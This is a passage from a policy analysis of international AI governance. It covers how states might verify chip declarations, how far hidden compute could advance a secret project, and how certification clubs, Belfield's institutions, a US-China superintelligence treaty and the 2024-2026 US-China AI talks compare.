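If nearly all advanced chips came from TSMC, states could do much of the counting at its factories in cooperation with Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan relies on this concentration and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. But Beijing would never agree to close SMIC, Huawei's main supplier. China would instead have to declare its production and let inspectors into SMIC's factories, the memory plants and the plants that assemble the finished chips.

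Counting the wafers that enter a factory would not be enough, because many of the chips on them do not work. If 35 percent of SMIC's chips worked but it reported only 33 percent, it could keep almost 6 percent of its working chips off the register. Inspectors could check its figures against the number of memory stacks that Chinese companies had made or imported, since each type of chip uses a fixed number of stacks. Smuggled memory would make this check less reliable.

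The inspectors would also learn which foreign machines SMIC depended on and where its production was failing. Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse inspections while those controls lasted. China would presumably ask for access to Nvidia's sales records and TSMC's factories in return. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China, so even deciding who should invite the inspectors could cause a dispute.

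Reports from the chips would become less useful too. Washington would not trust a record produced by a Huawei processor, and Beijing has already accused Nvidia of putting tracking features in the H20. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate monitoring devices would have an advantage because the two countries could make them together from older and simpler chips.

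### What 50,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Chinese companies were thought to have at the end of 2025, and hides another 50,000 (5 percent). Suppose also that a frontier training run in late 2026 uses 300,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The run may use more chips than that, since Baker and colleagues wrote that the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

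The run would take 30 million chip-days, so the hidden chips would need

30,000,000 / 50,000 = 600 days.

A secret project using hidden chips could finish sooner by waiting for more efficient training methods before it started. If the compute required falls tenfold every one to two years, the state could have a model as good as today's best in about 12 to 17 months, but it would not overtake the leading developers.

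The hidden chips could train less advanced models far faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the hidden chips could do that in less than three days.

The state could also skip training and copy a model from one of its declared laboratories. If each copy needed eight chips, the state could run 6,250 at once, each working on several tasks. That would be enough for a large hacking campaign, and a power meter used to detect training would not detect the running copies.

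If a state secretly put 50,000 AI chips in one building, they would draw about 50 megawatts, and satellites would probably detect the building unless the state had disguised it well. The state could instead spread the chips over 50 sites of 1,000 each, but training might then be slower, and more builders, technicians and electricity suppliers could reveal the secret.

An error of 5 percent would matter even more in an American declaration. By the estimates used earlier, the United States had about eight million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five percent of that would be 400,000, enough to complete the same frontier run in 75 days. China would therefore have reason to demand more precise checks on the United States than it accepted for itself.

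### Whether imperfect checks are worth having

McBride and Thierer doubt that developers would give inspectors enough access. They also argue that training advanced models is quickly becoming cheaper, so even if a treaty worked at first, inspectors would soon have too many developers to watch.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how intrusive strict checks could be. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that R1 already exceeded, and require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive information might leak and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

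Harack (2026) replies in *AI Verification* that new tools could make compliance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. In principle, that answers the objection about access, but several of the tools are still designs or small trials. The sceptics are also right that verification gets harder with time. Five years of work from 2025 would end in 2030, and by then a dangerous model may need only a small fraction of the chips it needs today. Baker and colleagues accept that checks cannot contain a given capability forever. They want inspectors to focus on the newest models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before similar models spread.

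Imperfect checks can still provide warning. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told senators considering the INF Treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Nuclear inspectors often think in terms of breakout time, the time a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Without any checks, the state in the example could secretly use all its chips and finish a frontier run in about a month. If inspections limited it to the 50,000 hidden chips, it would need at least a year. If informants and intelligence agencies had a 5 percent chance of exposing the project each month (an invented figure), their chance of catching it would rise from 5 percent over one month to 46 percent over a year.

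The state could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. Other governments would know at once but would have only about a month to respond. Checks provide little warning of a hacking campaign that uses a model the state already has. Partial verification is therefore much more useful for limits on training than for limits on use.

### Checking other democracies

A coalition that excluded China would need many of the same checks. Companies in member countries would still be tempted to skip safety tests, and smugglers would still try to buy chips there. Supermicro, whose servers featured in the alleged smuggling scheme, is an American company. Allies might also worry that Washington would excuse its own developers, or exempt any data centre that did work for its armed forces.

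An agreement limited to democracies could use less intrusive compliance checks. Journalists, courts and employees can expose wrongdoing more safely in democracies than in China, so members could rely more on one another's national regulators. But trade secrets would still cause friction, since OpenAI might be as reluctant to show its models to a French inspector as to a Chinese one.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that enforcing export controls would let governments try out methods that a wider agreement could use later. A coalition could also test power meters and other monitoring devices in its own data centres. But if it designed them without China, Chinese engineers would want to take them apart and perhaps change them before Beijing agreed to install any.

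## Designs between a closed club and universal membership

A coalition of democracies may find it hard to admit China later, and a regime open to everyone may never agree on strict standards. Several proposals are meant to avoid both problems. Some would let a group of democracies admit more members over time, or give different tasks to bodies with different members. Another would begin with the United States and China and invite everyone else to follow. The two governments have started discussing AI risks with each other, but without setting up a regime.

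### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether each country's regulators held developers to agreed minimum standards. Members could ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both bans to keep its own certificate, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries still outside.

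The first members would probably be rich democracies, because most of them already have capable regulators. Other countries could join once their regulators met the standards. Amodei describes a coalition growing in a similar way, but here a one-party state could join without giving up repression unless the founders made that a condition.

The proposal borrows from the bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. The United States, for example, does not let an airline add American routes if its home country's safety regulator falls below international standards. This gives the home country's government a strong reason to improve the regulator, and American officials do not have to inspect every plane.

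China has accepted rules that others wrote when it wanted access badly enough. It negotiated for 15 years to join the World Trade Organization, and in 2001 accepted some terms stricter than those for other members. In 1989, the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. China became an observer in 2005, passed an anti-money-laundering law the next year and joined in 2007.

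China has also admitted foreign inspectors to protect its access to a market. For more than a decade it kept American inspectors from examining the audits of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have forced those companies off American exchanges. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the inspectors, working in Hong Kong, reported full access. But two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina and four other state-owned companies had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, perhaps to keep their files private. Beijing might similarly open commercial AI laboratories to inspectors but move sensitive work elsewhere.

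China might find AI standards harder to accept because it sees itself as a leading power in AI and wants to help write them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 for exchanges with the United States on incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. The founders could invite Chinese observers while they were still drafting the standards. They would also have to convince Beijing that a certificate depended only on AI safety. Beijing might doubt this because the money-laundering task force suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, which had little to do with Russian banking rules.

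The threat to withhold chips is weaker now that Beijing has turned down most of the H200s it could have bought. A ban on imports would worry it more, but members would have to decide which goods to cover. A customs officer cannot tell whether a factory used an AI model to design a chair. If goods designed with AI counted, the ban could cover most of China's exports, and governments that depend on Chinese trade would be unlikely to enforce it. A ban on only AI services and products that contain a model would be more believable, but China would also lose less from it.

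The United States might refuse to join too. President Trump has said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI). A club without the United States and China would cover only about 10 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, by the UN panel's figures. Its members could still set conditions for selling AI in Europe and Japan, but they would hesitate to cut off the country that supplies their best models and defends many of them.

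### Different members for different tasks

States could also set different entry rules for different institutions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions that could support one another. First, each government would regulate frontier AI at home, with extra scrutiny for training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. Finally, the United States and its democratic allies would train frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

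The joint project would have to exclude rivals, because its members would share the technical knowledge they most want to protect. Belfield calls a project with both the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". His model is the F-35 fighter, for which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of access. The computers would be in the United States, and Washington would make the final decisions after consulting the others. He ranks the allied project against purely private and national projects on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and no allied project exists yet to test them against.

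Belfield hopes that the project would also reassure China. The United States could not easily plan a surprise attack with advanced AI if several allies knew about each large training run, and the members could show Beijing some of their safety assessments. This is a reasonable argument for preferring an allied project to a secret American one. However, Beijing might feel safer with American companies competing, as they do now, than with a project that pooled the resources of every leading chip-producing country and aimed for a clear lead. A few very large computing sites would also be easier to sabotage.

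The inspection agency has the greatest need to include rival states. Without China, it could reassure allies about one another but not about the foreign laboratories that worry them most. Belfield accepts that including every country with frontier developers would make undercutting less likely. But he expects the agency to begin with only American allies because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over export controls, and fear of espionage.

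The Soviet Union was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, although it resisted strict inspections until about 1963. By the time the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they had a decade of experience in the same organisation. An AI agency could reduce the risk of espionage by copying the IAEA's practice of letting a state reject particular inspectors. Belfield would also limit visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors might check a random sample of chips for tampering.

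The chip agreement can work without China at first, because it needs only the countries that control the supply. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has six to 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making advanced chips. But the agreement can influence China's behaviour only if China has a way to qualify for chips. Current export controls restrict China regardless of what it does about safety, while Belfield's plan would at least give it something to gain by complying.

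If China is outside the agency, it would have to let in inspectors from an organisation run by American allies, then trust Washington to release the chips if they reported that China was complying. Washington could still refuse because of Taiwan, trade or military competition. It would therefore make sense to bring China into the agency early but keep it out of the joint project. For the chip agreement to be credible, its members would have to promise not to withhold chips from a compliant state for unrelated reasons, which American presidents would be reluctant to do.

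China will matter more to the chip agreement if it becomes a chip exporter, just as the Soviet Union mattered to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it was a supplier. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's for its next flagship models. DeepSeek has failed at this before, and neither Alibaba nor Huawei has shown that it can export many chips. Still, Belfield's expectation that chip supply would stay concentrated in allied countries for the foreseeable future looks less likely to hold than it did in 2024.

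### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would include both the United States and China, whereas a coalition of democracies would exclude China. Their draft aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later add states with significant power or influence over AI. Other countries could join the agreement without a seat on the council, which would stay small so that it could revise the rules quickly.

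By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, another competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Even if no other state joined them, outsiders' share would start at only about 10 percent.

Members would keep using existing models and could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt such a country's attempt to build superintelligence, possibly through sabotage or even an armed attack.

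Below the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations is a second threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters makes these limits harder to evade. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, as in the earlier example, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in

10²² / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

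They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore use a small unmonitored cluster to avoid the approval process, but breaking the ban with one would be very slow.

More efficient training is a bigger problem. The frontier run in the earlier example would take about 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit. But if efficiency keeps improving at the rates assumed earlier, a run within the limit could produce a model as good as today's best within three to six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well. Democracies would find this hard to enforce, because it would mean telling university scientists what they could study and publish. The council could instead keep lowering the thresholds, but this would bring more ordinary work under inspection.

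Even at the start, the rules would reach far beyond the leading companies. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. An Indian or French laboratory with 17 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility under rules that the United States and China had agreed on. Smaller countries already resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and they might see these rules as another privilege for great powers.

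The two founders could also deadlock. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding a data centre, neither could outvote the other. The draft gives a large role to each country's own intelligence gathering, which would help them detect cheating but not settle disputes about the evidence. If either founder left, the other would have little reason to continue.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They admit that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, and that it could create some new risks of authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. Someone who expected developers to learn to control superintelligence in time would reject that tradeoff.

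A halt has some support in Congress. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. But a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump has rejected much milder limits. China's government talks about keeping AI under human control but has not proposed stopping its development. The proposal includes a staged plan that would build up to the full agreement, so governments could try the early steps without committing to all of it.

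### Talks without a regime

The United States and China have so far chosen a much more modest approach. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was planning to hand this decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. But the agreement showed that they could set a limit on military AI without first settling their dispute over chips.

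Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to udn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that it was part of the two countries' trade talks. This put senior officials who could make deals in charge of the AI talks, but a trade dispute might now interrupt the discussions on safety.

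Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, hold another dialogue in November, and sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the United States led by at least a year, which is longer than most comparisons of models suggest, and said he would rather not "integrate" with China while America was ahead.

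On 10 November, Bessent described a more cooperative programme in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the US and China expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of AI, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences, and ten days later he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

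The two men's statements are compatible as long as cooperation does not require anyone to slow down. A government can share a test for whether a model helps make pathogens and still let its companies develop models as fast as they like. The difficulty will come when a test finds a serious danger, because if an American company delayed its model, a Chinese competitor could gain several weeks. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri raises the next question, which is what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be the first to limit companies, and Trump's remarks suggest he would resist it.

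### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that a human should always take part in the decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

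But the promise does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, as VOA noted. China's account says that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The public therefore has only the US account of the most important result. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander who approved a whole operation in advance and let AI choose every target might still comply with the promise as Bessent described it.

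The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Their armed forces had discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai in the week of the summit. These meetings might be more effective than a general promise at keeping an accident with a military AI system from turning into a battle, provided both sides continue them when relations are bad.

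udn reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. No public account of it seems to have appeared by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the two sides met, let alone whether the incident channel is working. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" with its new chip controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

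These talks give China and the United States warnings and some protection against misunderstanding, but other countries get only what the two choose to pass on. Either side could hide an incident, deterred only by the wish to keep receiving warnings, and a government may never learn of a company's secret tests. The Carnegie Endowment opposes offering China chips in return for safety commitments, a position that would rule out the strongest reward for doing more.

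Each government can also control its own exports without a treaty. Anews reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. If the United States adopted similar controls, both countries would reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists without having to open their laboratories. Such controls would not help much with models already published for anyone to download.

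### How the designs compare

The coverage figures below use the UN panel's estimates of computing power. The other columns are rough judgements about the position in December 2026.

| Design | Coverage | Strictness | Verification needs | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification club | At least 75% with the United States; at most 10% without it and China | Moderate, since many countries must be able to meet the standard | Audits of national regulators | Possible among allies; American membership doubtful |
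| Belfield's separate bodies | At least 75% at first; about 90% or more if China joins the agency | High for the joint project, moderate for the agency | Chip register and inspections of large data centres | Chip controls exist; an agency that includes China is unlikely soon |
| US-China core | About 90% at the start | Very high | Continuous access to most AI chips, plus checks on research | Very low |
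| Bilateral talks | About 90%, but only for incidents and a few other risks | Low | Almost none for warnings; promises about military AI are very hard to check | Under way |

Governments could combine some of these designs. The incident channel would fit with any of the others, and a body that certified countries could use inspection reports from Belfield's agency. But an allied project to train the most powerful models would be incompatible with the draft superintelligence agreement, because the project's first frontier training run would exceed the agreement's limit about a thousandfold. Before building such a project, the United States and its allies would have to decide whether to try to win the race to superintelligence or to stop it.
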